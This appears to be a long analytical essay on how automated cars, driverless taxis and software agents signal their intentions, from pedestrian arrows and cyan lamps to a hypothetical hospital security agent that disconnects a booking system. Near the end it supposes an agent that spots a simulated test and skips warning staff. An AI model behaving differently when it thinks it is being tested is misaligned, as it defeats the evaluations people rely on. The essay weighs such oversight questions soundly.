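Research on drivers only partly supports the argument. In *Ipsilateral and contralateral warnings* (De Winter, Hu and Petermeijer, 2022), 34 people watched videos of a motorway in which a stationary car blocked the lane ahead and another vehicle made one side unsafe. A voice named either the escape route ("Go left") or the hazard ("Danger right"), and people pressed a key to choose a side. In the hardest case, with a one-second video and the escape route on the right, 87% chose correctly with "go" and 84% with "danger", compared with 58% when they heard only beeps. Speed and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two wordings, but people preferred "go".

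De Winter and colleagues review earlier studies that disagree about whether drivers respond faster to the escape direction or the hazard direction. In one, drivers in fog responded faster to the escape direction when they had two seconds and to the hazard direction when they had four, as the Delft argument predicts. Another study covered the same range of times and found faster responses to the hazard direction throughout. Any directional message seems to help people who cannot see the danger, but the evidence that it should instruct them which way to escape is weak.

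Arrows are also ambiguous, because drivers already use flashing arrows and lamps to show which way they will turn. A pedestrian who reads a "go left" arrow as "I am going left" will move right, which is the wrong way. Unlike the Delft participants, who knew what the arrows meant, a pedestrian on the street would have to guess.

### When the car and the pedestrian choose the same side

The arrows are mainly useful when a car has to swerve. The table shows when that might happen, assuming a dry road, a delay of 0.2 seconds before the car responds, braking at 8 m/s² and sideways acceleration of 5 m/s².

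| Speed | Distance covered in 1.1 s | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 1.5 m sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.2 m | 6.0 m | 8.1 m |
| 50 km/h | 15.3 m | 14.8 m | 13.5 m |
| 70 km/h | 21.4 m | 27.5 m | 19.0 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, while the time needed to move sideways stays the same. At 70 km/h, a car 1.1 seconds away cannot stop but might just be able to steer round someone. At 30 km/h, an automated car in the Delft street could have stopped with 3 metres to spare, so the arrows were useful there only because the driver had no brakes.

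Automatic emergency steering often relies on the pedestrian continuing to walk at the same speed, but Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite simulator research in which people facing an imminent collision sped up, stepped back or froze. Suppose a woman is crossing at 1.4 metres per second, and the car swerves to pass 1.5 metres behind where it predicts she will be. If she freezes half a second before it arrives, she will be 0.7 metres short of that point and only 0.8 metres from the car's centre line. If she steps back, she will be even closer. The Delft researchers counted any distance under 1 metre as a collision.

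Something like this happened in the lorry scenario, where the collisions happened when the driver steered to pass behind the pedestrian. In the corner scenario, drivers often swerved onto the pavement. On a real street, other people might have been there, and an arrow meant for the person on the crossing would not have warned them.

The researchers suggest linking the display continuously to the car's planned path. This would keep the arrows accurate, but an arrow that reverses with half a second left is no use to someone who has already started to move. They also suggest showing a direction only when it is unambiguous for both sides, for example when the pedestrian is within a metre of the pavement. This simpler rule seems better. The car could also look for a path that stays clear whether the pedestrian walks on, stops or steps back, and brake in its own lane if it finds none.

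### Horns and spoken warnings

A horn reaches people who are not looking at the car. *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians* (2025) describes an experiment in which people crossed in front of a vehicle on a fixed track. When they entered the area ahead of it, they were warned by a tram-like bell from the vehicle, an alert on their smartphone, both or neither.

*Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), which also used a vehicle on a fixed track, measured the time between one party leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it. The average was 3.0 seconds without a warning and 3.4 with one. For people wearing headphones, the improvement was statistically significant and did not depend on the type of warning. The vehicle was noisy, so people without headphones may have heard it coming anyway. A three-second gap is comfortable,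 so these results don't show how people react to a horn one second before impact.

A horn also gives no direction. It may make someone look up and jump clear, or stop in the lane. Stopping is fine if the car is about to halt, but dangerous if the car is swerving to pass behind them. Words could give a direction, but "Go left" took 0.6 seconds to say in the experiment with drivers, more than half the time available in Delft.

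Automatic horns can also sound when nobody is in danger. InsideEVs' *Waymo cars honk at each other* reports that Waymo programmed its driverless taxis to honk when another vehicle reversed too close. In a San Francisco car park, the taxis set each other off at night. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions that kept residents awake until Waymo prepared a software update. Frequent false alarms could dull people's response to horns, as they can dull pilots' response to TCAS alerts.

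A horn is most useful two or three seconds before a potential collision, when the person has not noticed the car and the car may not be able to stop. With less time left, the car should already be braking, and sounding the horn should never delay the brakes.

### Braking without a message

If a car can stop before it reaches a pedestrian, it should usually brake hard and display no message. The pedestrian is then safe whether she walks on, freezes or steps back, whereas a message might send her into another lane. Braking without a message is also best when she has no time to respond to one.

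On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries, according to the US road safety regulator, which opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before it hit her (Education Week, 2026).

A car braking at 8 metres per second squared loses that much speed in about 0.6 seconds, roughly as long as the Tsinghua volunteers took just to notice a car. No display could have got the child out of the way in that time. Braking removed at least 87% of the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed.

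Braking helps even if the car cannot stop. On a wet road, a car might slow by only 5 metres per second squared. If it were travelling at 50 km/h and was 1.1 seconds away from a pedestrian, it would still hit her at about 30 km/h, but it would arrive 0.2 seconds later than without braking, giving her time to walk another 30 centimetres.

Hard braking can endanger people inside the car and in the traffic behind it. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports injuries to test drivers inside the cars. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a driver who ran into the back of a Waymo taxi yielding to a pedestrian was cited for following too closely. Traffic behind the car therefore needs a signal, such as brake lights or a radio hazard notice, even when the pedestrian doesn't.

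Braking can also leave people unsure how close they came to being hit. In San Francisco, a Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of a two-year-old who had fallen on a crossing. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*, reports that her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her. A message such as "stopped for you", shown after the car had stopped, might have reassured him without distracting anyone during the emergency.

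### A car that blocks the road as a warning

Drivers and pedestrians also recognise braking immediately, but they do not recognise every emergency manoeuvre as quickly. Colley, Fabian and Rukzio of Ulm University tested an unfamiliar manoeuvre with 17 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator (*Investigating the Effects of External Communication and Automation Behavior on Manual Drivers*, 2022).

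Each participant approached a junction with a green light. Parked cars partly hid a side street, where an automated car was waiting at the red light with a fire engine coming up behind it. The automated car either mounted the kerb to let the fire engine past or drove forward and blocked the junction so that nobody could enter the fire engine's path.

Both times, the car's front display read "Nearing fire truck" and orange arrows moved along its sides. When it blocked the junction, it also projected two red lines onto the road to show where it was heading.

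| Measure | Car pulled over | Car blocked the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 0 | 6 |
| Distance kept from the fire engine | 3.4 m | 18.3 m |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| Understanding (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Blocking the junction kept drivers away from the fire engine, but six of the 17 drives ended in an accident, presumably with the car that was meant to protect the driver. The researchers suspect that people would drive more carefully on a real road. Even so, accidents in about a third of drives are far too many for a safety measure.

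The wording may have contributed to the confusion. "Nearing fire truck" gives the reason for the manoeuvre but does not describe it, and a driver with a green light most needed to know that a car was about to stop across the road. Five people said the moving arrows left them unsure whether the car would keep driving. Because the car had displays in both versions, the study cannot show whether the displays helped or made the confusion worse.

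Displays did seem to help in another part of the study, where drivers met a three-car deadlock at a junction, like the one in the later light-band experiment. The display showed whether the automated car would go first. All three accidents in this scenario happened without a display, and drivers got through the junction in an average of 7.9 seconds with a display, compared with 10.6 seconds without. They had time to look at the car, and it was behaving more or less as they expected.

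Pulling over is safer until drivers have learned what a blocking car means. If a car must block a junction, it should enter only when approaching drivers have room to stop. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes one second to react needs about 26 metres to stop.

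## What driverless taxis may signal, and what happens at emergency scenes

In October 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, proposed a new cyan (green-blue) lamp for automated vehicles to show that software is driving. The lamp would stay lit in the same way whether the car was about to stop, turn or pull away, so it is not an intention signal. It may still help police and firefighters, but at an emergency scene they also need to know whether the car is going to move.

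### The American draft rule

NHTSA announced the proposal on 23 October and published it three days later, with comments due by 25 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* (2026) gives the notice's official title as "Modernization of FMVSS No. 108 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles". FMVSS No. 108 is the federal standard for vehicle lighting, and ADS stands for automated driving system.

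The cyan lamps would be optional. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* lists the conditions for companies that fit them. The lamps could be on only while the automated system is driving and nobody in the car has to watch the road. They would have to shine steadily and all switch on and off together. The front, back, left and right of the car would each have one or two lamps, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, and the car could have no other cyan lights along its body.

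NHTSA wants to help police and other road users tell driverless cars from those with human drivers. It also wants to avoid a patchwork of lights that could confuse or distract people, as Claims Journal's *Green-Blue Lights on the Road Could Soon Mean a Driverless Car* (2026) reports. Dow (2026), in *NHTSA proposes cyan lights for robotaxis, following Mercedes/China*, gives the more specific reason that rescuers who find an empty driver's seat need to know there may be no missing driver to look for.

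That is a good reason for the lamp, but the draft may not fully achieve it. The lamp depends on the automated system being in control, so it could go out if a crash disables the system or cuts the power. Rescuers would then see an empty seat and no cyan light. They could not conclude that a person had been driving, because a driverless car without the lamps would also be legal.

According to EconoTimes, NHTSA has not quantified the safety benefit and says it has too little information to require the lamps on every automated vehicle. Proposals like this often take several months or more to become final.

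The lamp's main use for pedestrians is to show that it is pointless to look for a nod from the driver. It would not help the woman at the kerb who thinks a car is braking for her when it is braking for a cyclist, because the lamp would be on both while the car braked and when it drove off.

It could even mislead people who have learned a different meaning for the colour. The light band that Colley and colleagues tested in virtual reality pulsed cyan when the car was giving way. Under the draft, a car that was not giving way would also show cyan, and only the pulsing would distinguish the two signals. A company wanting to use such a band in the United States would probably have to choose another colour.

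### The UN, China and Mercedes-Benz

Mercedes-Benz was the first to propose the lamps, for its Drive Pilot system, and tested turquoise ones in California and Nevada between 2023 and 2025. Drive Pilot lets the person in the driver's seat stop watching the road under certain conditions. A police officer who sees that person reading can tell from the lamps that the car is driving itself.

On a driverless taxi, the same lamps would mean that there may be nobody inside who can drive. An officer who wants the Mercedes moved can ask the person in it to take over, but has to contact the company to get the taxi moved. The American draft uses one signal for both, so the officer would still have to look through the window to see whether there is someone to ask.

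A United Nations task force is writing a separate regulation on the same kind of lamp. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, summarises the working draft of 7 September 2026. The draft's requirements apply only if a manufacturer fits the lamps, and it tentatively states that nothing prevents a ban on their use. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal from the same date that cites smoother passage for emergency vehicles as one reason for the lamps.

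| | US draft | UN working draft and proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Cyan | Blue-green |
| Required? | No | No |
| Position | Front, rear and both sides | Front and rear; the proposal would make side lamps optional |
| Flashing | Not allowed | Not allowed under the proposal |
| Brightness | – | Separate levels for day and night |
| When lit | Software is driving and no occupant has to watch the road | Software is driving |

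The UN proposal would allow manufacturers to combine the marker lamp with a direction indicator. When the indicator flashed, the marker on that side would switch off. This is sensible, because it is more urgent for other drivers to know that a car is turning than to know whether it is driving itself.

At an October 2025 meeting, Japan's representative urged that the lamp regulation be ready by mid-2026, when the UN expected to finish its main regulation on automated driving. The task force is behind that timetable. France and Japan supported at that meeting making the lamps visible from all directions, for pedestrians as well as police (GlobalAutoRegs, *TF AVSR*, 2025). By March 2026, the open questions included rooftop lamps and compliance with the Vienna Convention, a treaty on road traffic (GlobalAutoRegs, *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements*, 2026).

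In July, the task force asked governments whether the lamps should cover parking, among other situations (GlobalAutoRegs' *AV signalling* (2026) lists the questions). The answer matters at emergency scenes, where a taxi that has pulled over can look the same as one waiting to pull out. A lamp that stayed on in both cases would not help anyone tell them apart.

China's position is less settled than Dow's headline implies. Potter says the country is still studying ways to identify cars with higher levels of automation. Tran and colleagues found that most of the publicly documented driverless vehicles there appear to have no dedicated external display.

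### From hundreds of designs to a few lamps

The review by Tran and colleagues compares 620 publications with what companies have built and what regulators allow. It finds that researchers explore many designs, companies put few of them on the road, and regulators permit a minimal set.

Google filed the first known patent for notifying pedestrians in 2013. By 2020, another research team had counted 70 design concepts from universities and industry, including projected zebra crossings, text displays and robotic eyes. Researchers published about 90 to 100 papers a year on the topic between 2019 and 2024. The review singles out two deployments, a rooftop display on Waymo's taxis and turquoise lamps on Mercedes cars, and attributes both to company decisions rather than a common standard.

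Some of this narrowing comes from ordinary engineering constraints, since a display has to survive rain and vibration, be cheap enough to manufacture and not resemble a brake light. The evidence is also hard for a regulator to use. Experiments in virtual reality tend to show clear benefits, while those with physical prototypes have more mixed results. Tran and colleagues could not combine the results statistically, partly because studies used the same name for different measurements. It is therefore unsurprising that NHTSA has no figure for the benefit of its much simpler lamp.

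Researchers mostly agree on simple visual cues that show what a vehicle is about to do, but the lamp that regulators are closest to approving shows only whether software is driving. There is a reasonable case for starting with this lamp, because whether software is driving rarely changes from one second to the next. The lamp will therefore nearly always be accurate, whereas a display that announces a stop can become wrong as soon as the car changes its plan.

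Few of the publications examine what happens when a signal fails. The review's examples of people a vehicle might communicate with include pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, but not emergency workers. Yet regulators cite police and emergency vehicles as reasons for the new lamps. An experiment with firefighters working around a stopped taxi would be more relevant to that argument than another simulated crossing.

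### Signals from a vehicle that has stopped

Regulators differ in how they treat a display that no rule mentions. In the United States, NHTSA considers whether an extra lamp would impair the lights required by the standard, typically by looking at its flashing pattern, brightness, colour and position. At the UN, experts were considering a stricter approach in December 2025. Driving Vision News' *Consolidated Resolution on the Common Specification of Light Source Categories (R.E.5)* (2025) describes a proposal to prohibit any lamp that the UN's rules on installing vehicle lighting do not list. The carmakers' international association, OICA, asked for several exceptions.

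The more permissive approach allows displays like the one on the roof of Waymo's taxis. Waymo has used it to show passengers' initials, so that they can find their taxi, and to show drivers behind that the taxi is waiting for a pedestrian. A driver who understands the second message is less likely to mistake the stop for a fault, overtake and hit the pedestrian.

The most familiar signal a stuck driverless car can give is its hazard lights. NHTSA has written that the lighting standard does not allow a vehicle to switch them on automatically for reasons unrelated to their original purpose, or in ways that could confuse people about their meaning. Using them when the car is stranded in a traffic lane is presumably close to that purpose, but using them to tell a pedestrian to cross probably is not.

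Hazard lights use the same lamps as the direction indicators, so a car with its hazard lights flashing cannot show which way it will pull out. The October draft would also limit some requirements for hazard-light controls to vehicles that people can drive manually. A firefighter who reached into a taxi without a steering wheel might therefore find no hazard-light switch to warn approaching traffic.

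Driverless lorries raise a similar problem because they have nobody to put out warning signals when they stop. On American highways, the driver of a stopped lorry normally has to put out three reflective triangles or at least six flares. The driverless-lorry company Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates lorries, to let it use flashing amber beacons on the cab instead. The agency granted a five-year exemption starting on 7 October 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Trucks Get Green Light for Flashing Amber Brake Lights*.

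Aurora had tried the beacons on 34 lorries over three months and more than 500,000 miles, as PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?* reports. The beacons were on for nearly ten hours, and nobody reported a crash during that time. This is weak evidence of safety. Even if crashes happened on average once every three and a half hours of use, there would still be about a 6% chance of having none in ten hours. The beacons were off for almost all of the 500,000 miles, so the mileage adds little to the evidence.

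One clear advantage of the beacons is that nobody has to walk along the road to place them. But a driver can put triangles some distance behind the lorry, so they can give earlier warning than beacons on the cab.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across a large part of the city. Some Waymo taxis stopped in the street or at junctions, many with their hazard lights flashing, and traffic built up around them. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

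Waymo published an explanation three days later. It had designed its taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. But when a taxi's software was uncertain, it could send a request for staff to confirm its choice. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some taxis waited long enough to add to the congestion.

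Such a backlog can grow quickly. To use invented numbers, suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 20 taxis a minute. After ten minutes, 200 taxis are waiting, and the next one to join will wait five minutes. The queue grows whenever requests arrive faster than people can answer them, so a system that works well when one taxi needs help can fail when the whole fleet meets the same problem.

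The hazard lights correctly marked each taxi as an obstacle, but they did not show that it might drive off as soon as an answer came. Someone behind it could reasonably have taken it for a broken-down car and started to pull round it just as it moved. A fire crew would have had the same difficulty, with more at stake if they had to walk in front of the taxi or run a hose across its path.

The table compares what emergency workers would want to know about a stopped taxi with what its lights could show.

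| Question | Cyan lamps | Hazard lights | A message that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is software driving? | Yes, if fitted and lit | No answer | "No driver" |
| Will it move? | No answer | No answer | "Waiting, may move" or "Locked, will not move" |
| Does the company know it is stuck? | No answer | No answer | "Staff contacted" |
| How can we move it? | No answer | No answer | A telephone number or a talk button |

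"Locked, will not move" is the most valuable of these messages, provided the taxi cannot move until somebody releases it. If the software could still move the taxi, the message would be more dangerous than hazard lights, because people would walk in front of the taxi without watching it.

Cyan lamps would have made little difference that evening. San Franciscans already recognise Waymo's taxis, but they had no indication of how long the taxis would stay. A message such as "waiting for instructions" would have helped drivers decide to go round them, although it would not have cleared the junction. Waymo needed more staff to answer the taxis' requests, or taxis that sent fewer requests, to do that. Waymo said it was updating its software so that the taxis would take account of a power failure and act more decisively.

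### Reaching a human in California

California regulates communication between emergency workers and driverless-car companies more closely than it regulates the lights on the cars. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has required these companies to staff a telephone line for emergency officials at all times. Each car must also have a two-way voice device so that an official standing beside it can talk to a person at the company. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.

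Thirty seconds is a reasonable time to answer a call about an awkwardly parked taxi, but it is long for a fire engine, which covers more than 400 metres in that time at 50 km/h. The person who answers must then find the right taxi, understand the scene and get the taxi to move. A limit on the time until the taxi is out of the way would be closer to what emergency workers need, though harder to meet when stationary traffic fills the road around it.

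Under the same law, officials can also send a company an electronic message that marks out an area for its cars to leave or avoid. The company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes. A taxi travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 kilometres in that time, so one nearby may reach the fire before it receives the instruction. The message works best for keeping away taxis that would arrive later.

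An official who closes an area to driverless taxis is instructing the company that operates them, whereas a pedestrian can only respond to what a taxi signals. The official still needs the company to report what its taxis are doing, not just confirm that it received the message. If the company reported that 12 taxis were inside the area, that nine were leaving and that three could not move, a fire chief could send people to the three.

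A voice link can also be hard to use when firefighters are wearing breathing apparatus beside a running pump, and a dozen taxis with the same problem can generate a dozen calls. A light or short text showing whether a taxi will move needs no conversation, and everyone at the scene can see it at once. It is best to use both, the display to show whether it is safe to walk past and the voice link to get the taxi moved.

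### Should the signals be standard?

The main argument for a standard is that signals should mean the same thing on every taxi, as brake lights do on every car, because people in an emergency have no time to learn each company's own. A police officer may meet taxis from several companies in one shift, and a visitor may meet one for the first time when it is blocking an ambulance.

The main argument against standardising now is that nobody yet has good evidence about which signals work, particularly in danger. Once millions of cars carry a lamp, changing its meaning is expensive and confusing. Allowing only listed lamps could also make it harder to test better ones on real roads. NHTSA's optional lamp is a compromise, but making it optional loses much of the benefit of a standard. If half of all driverless cars had cyan lamps, people still couldn't assume that a car without them had a driver.

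Some people might also take advantage of a car they could identify as driverless. A pedestrian who expects software to brake more reliably than a person may step out in front of it, and a driver may cut in. The lamp would be accurate, but these people would be trusting the car too much. This objection is weaker for taxis that are already easy to recognise by their roof sensors than for private cars that look like any other.

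Drivers could also fake the signal. If police learn that cyan lamps mean the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road, a driver who wants to use a phone has a reason to buy and attach a set. Officers would need a way to check, such as registration records showing which cars have an approved system. Even those records would show only that the car can drive itself, not whether it was doing so at the time.

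On balance, regulators should settle the colour of the identification lamp now, because its meaning is simple and a mix of colours would be hard to undo. They should leave displays that announce a stop or advise pedestrians open to experiment. The most urgent need is a standard way for a stopped vehicle to show whether it may start moving again. Emergency workers could clearly use that signal, and a manufacturer can make it reliable by locking the brakes before a light shows that the vehicle will stay still.

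## Software agents that act while an incident is under way

People can walk round a stopped taxi even if they don't know when it will move. But when a software agent shuts down a hospital's booking system, the people who rely on it may see only an error message, which would look the same if the system had crashed or an attacker had switched it off.

An agent of this kind is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. A company might use one to watch its network and respond to break-ins. The agent takes orders from the security team, but its actions also affect bystanders, who never asked it for anything. If it takes a service offline, customers cannot log in. If it revokes an employee's access, that person may lose an hour's work, and if it sends thousands of people a mistaken warning, some will act on it. Other agents can be bystanders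 too, such as one that is rescheduling appointments in a system about to go down.

A software agent can often choose when to act, so it may be able to give notice first, unlike a car one second from a pedestrian, which has to act at once. How much notice the agent can give depends on how fast the danger is growing and on who else might read the message.

### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), date from January. Microsoft's are a 37-page draft from September, meant to guide models from 2027 onwards (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). These documents describe what developers are aiming for, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledged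 in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

In its revised Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are unsure of (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Anthropic wants Claude to avoid actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* (Mowshowitz) lists being non-deceptive and non-manipulative among the parts of honesty that Anthropic describes. Microsoft's draft rules bar models from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, 2026). That rule mainly helps the people who supervise a model, because a receptionist looking at an error message cannot see the model's reasoning.

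OpenAI's 2025 version prohibited deception and other high-risk activities "unless explicitly authorized". During a break-in, a security team might well authorise an agent to deceive the intruder, but a false notice posted for the intruder would also deceive the staff.

In the same version, OpenAI told models to limit side effects by preferring approaches that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users and non-users. Before an irreversible step, a model should prepare for a crash or an order to stop, for example by backing up data. But the rule did not require the model to warn non-users. In its example, a model checks with a user before deleting that user's own old emails.

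Sending a warning could break an agent's rules. OpenAI listed sending emails as a side effect, and wrote that a model helping someone through a difficult situation with a peer should never message the peer on its own initiative. This is sensible for a quarrel between colleagues, but during an incident it could leave an agent allowed to disconnect a system without being allowed to tell the people using it.

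The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override the side-effects rule, which previously sat at the highest level of authority, where they could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Bystanders still have some reason to object, because the rule protects them and users can now waive it. The revision also makes care, including attention to the circumstances of those affected, one of its five values. This general value is closer to a duty towards bystanders, but it does not settle who should get a warning or when.

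In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI promised that people using products such as ChatGPT would have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" when life is at risk. This helps people who ask, but a patient who doesn't know that their appointment is about to disappear has no reason to ask. OpenAI did not want its models to report wrongdoing on their own. Its staff could review a case and refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police, but the review would take too long if the danger were a minute away.

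The simplest solution is for whoever deploys the agent to authorise warnings in advance. OpenAI's 2025 version required an agreed scope for an agent's work and suggested recording it in a form with fields for permitted tools, limits on their use, a deadline and a maximum cost. The form had no specific field for people the agent must warn, but a hospital could list them in the space for additional details.

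All three companies want models to accept being stopped. OpenAI's 2025 version required every scope to include a time when the agent stops, and stop orders also had to reach any agents it had given work to. The 2026 revision adds a section on supporting oversight, correction and shutdown. Anthropic's highest priority is that Claude not undermine legitimate human oversight, including decisions to shut it down. Microsoft's draft bars models from using deception or other means to escape the control of authorised people or systems, according to the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026).

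Only authorised people can stop an agent, because an intruder could otherwise halt the response by pretending to be a nurse. A nurse who urgently needs the booking system is probably not authorised, and so needs a quick way to reach someone who is.

### What one agent can tell another

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents built by different companies exchange tasks and work together. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes its four main objects. An *agent card* identifies an agent, what it can do and how to authenticate it. A *task* is a piece of work with an identifier, a state and a history. A *message* can contain text, files, links or structured data, and an *artifact* is whatever the task produces. The protocol assumes that agents do not share their internal plans with each other, unlike cars that broadcast their planned paths.

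The table lists four of the task states in Google Cloud's technical reference *REST Resource* and what another agent still could not tell from each.

| State | Meaning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent is processing the task | Whether it is reading a log or about to cut a connection |
| Input required | The agent needs an answer before it can go on | What it will do if nobody answers |
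| Canceled | The task ended before completion | Whether the agent undid the steps it had already taken |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | Whether the service is running |

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol has no task state that announces an imminent action affecting others. HexDocs' *A2A.Task.Status*, the documentation for one software library that implements the protocol, lists nine states, none of which does this. In that library, a task's status consists of a state, an optional message and a timestamp, with no separate field for an imminent action. An agent can put a warning in the message, but other agents will reliably act on it only if their developers have agreed on a format.

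The warning also has to arrive in time. The Agentic AI Foundation lists one operation for looking up a task and another for subscribing to its updates. If an agent looks up the task every 30 seconds and a warning is posted 10 seconds before the action, the agent has only a one-in-three chance of seeing it in time. Subscribing avoids the wait between lookups. An agent with no part in the task may not have the task identifier that both operations require, so the agent about to act should message it directly.

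### A hypothetical case: disconnecting a hospital's booking system

Suppose that at 2:00 pm a hospital's security agent detects an intruder using a stolen account on the booking system. The agent estimates that the intruder will reach the patient records in ten minutes. The hospital has authorised the agent to disconnect the booking system, which would stop the intruder but leave staff unable to see or change appointments. Two other agents use the system. One moves appointments when a clinic runs late, and the other restarts failed services.

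The security agent could send staff this message:

> The security agent will disconnect the booking system by 2:10 pm to contain a security incident. Print today's appointment list now. Once the system is offline, book on paper. If the disconnection could endanger a patient, call the duty manager.

The message takes about ten seconds to read. It combines a statement with instructions, as Autoland's cabin announcements do. It gives no telephone number, since an intruder could send a forged copy with a different one. Staff should already have the number of the duty manager, who can order the agent to wait.

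The other agents need more precise information, in fixed fields that they can process without interpreting a sentence.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Disconnect the booking system from the network |
| Time | 2:10:00 pm at the latest |
| Affects | All bookings and changes |
| Before then | Finish open changes and start no new ones |
| Afterwards | Do not restart or reconnect the system |
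| Who can reverse it | Duty manager or security team |
| Next update | 2:30 pm |
| Proof of sender | Digital signature |

The instruction not to restart the system matters most, because without it the agent that restarts failed services might treat the disconnection as a fault, repair it and let the intruder back in.

With less time, the security agent has to leave things out.

| Time to spare | Staff | Other agents | Human approval |
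|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | The full message | The full message | The agent asks the duty manager |
| One minute | "Booking system goes offline in one minute. Save now, then use paper." | "Start no new changes. Do not restart." | Only if the duty manager is already on the line |
| One second | A message straight after the disconnection | "Do not restart", sent with the disconnection | The agent relies on permission given earlier |

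Ten minutes is enough time for someone to object. If a nurse is about to use the system to find an operating theatre for an emergency, the duty manager could delay the disconnection until the nurse has finished. The hospital also has to decide in advance what the agent should do if the duty manager doesn't answer. Otherwise the agent might wait for approval, like the taxis in San Francisco, while the intruder reaches the records. Disconnecting is a reasonable default, because the hospital can reconnect a booking system but cannot get stolen records back.

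With one minute's warning, a receptionist who is talking to a patient may not look at the screen in time, even though the short message takes about three seconds to read. A loudspeaker announcement would reach more people.

If the agent has only one second to act, it should disconnect the system before it alerts staff. A language model could take more than a second to write a message, so the hospital should have the text ready. A message sent after the disconnection is no longer an intention signal, but staff can still learn from it that the outage is deliberate and that they should not try to fix it.

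When the agent first suspects a break-in, it could also send a conditional warning such as "The booking system may go offline without notice this afternoon. Print your lists now." This would work like the traffic advisory that pilots get before a command to climb or descend. Staff would be ready even if the agent later had only a second to act. But if most of these warnings were not followed by a shutdown, staff would soon stop printing their lists.

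Developers could test their agents on this case by simulating the hospital, varying the time available, and recording how often the agent warns staff before acting and whether its warnings are true. An agent that recognises the simulation might not warn anyone, since no real patients are at risk. OpenAI's 2026 revision addresses this by requiring models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test.

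### Would a warning help the intruder?

Unlike a pedestrian warned by a car, an intruder who reads the hospital's message can use it to do more harm. With up to ten minutes before the agent acts, the intruder could copy whatever is within reach, delete evidence or create another way in. A one-second warning would be of little use to either the intruder or staff. Longer warnings help both, so secrecy is most valuable when staff also have the most to gain from a warning.

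One way to weigh the two is to warn staff if

benefit of the warning > chance that the intruder reads it × extra harm the intruder then does

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intruder who reads the warning would do 20 times as much harm as the warning prevents. The hospital should then send it only if the chance of the intruder reading it is below 5%. If the intruder has a stolen staff account, the chance is probably higher than that for an email to all staff, but it might be lower for a telephone call to each ward.

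The agent can also tell staff less. The message "The booking system may go offline soon. Print your lists now" is true and useful but leaves out the reason and the exact time. An intruder who read this message might still guess the reason, but would be less sure how much time was left.

Announcing "routine maintenance" would hide more, but it would be a lie. Staff who believed it might put off printing their lists and would have less reason to report anything suspicious. They might also distrust the next genuine maintenance notice. Withholding the reason for ten minutes is much easier to defend, provided the agent explains once the system is offline and the intruder can no longer use the information.

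Sometimes the agent can avoid the conflict by acting in two stages. It could first block the stolen account and the system's internet connection unannounced, then give staff ten minutes' notice before shutting down the whole system. Intruders who have lost their connection cannot respond to the warning, although a program they left running inside the hospital might keep doing damage. This works only if staff can use the booking system without the internet.

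If suddenly losing the system could endanger a patient, someone should telephone the department that uses it before the agent disconnects it, even at some risk of alerting the intruder. Stolen records can cause serious harm, but a delayed emergency operation could kill someone.
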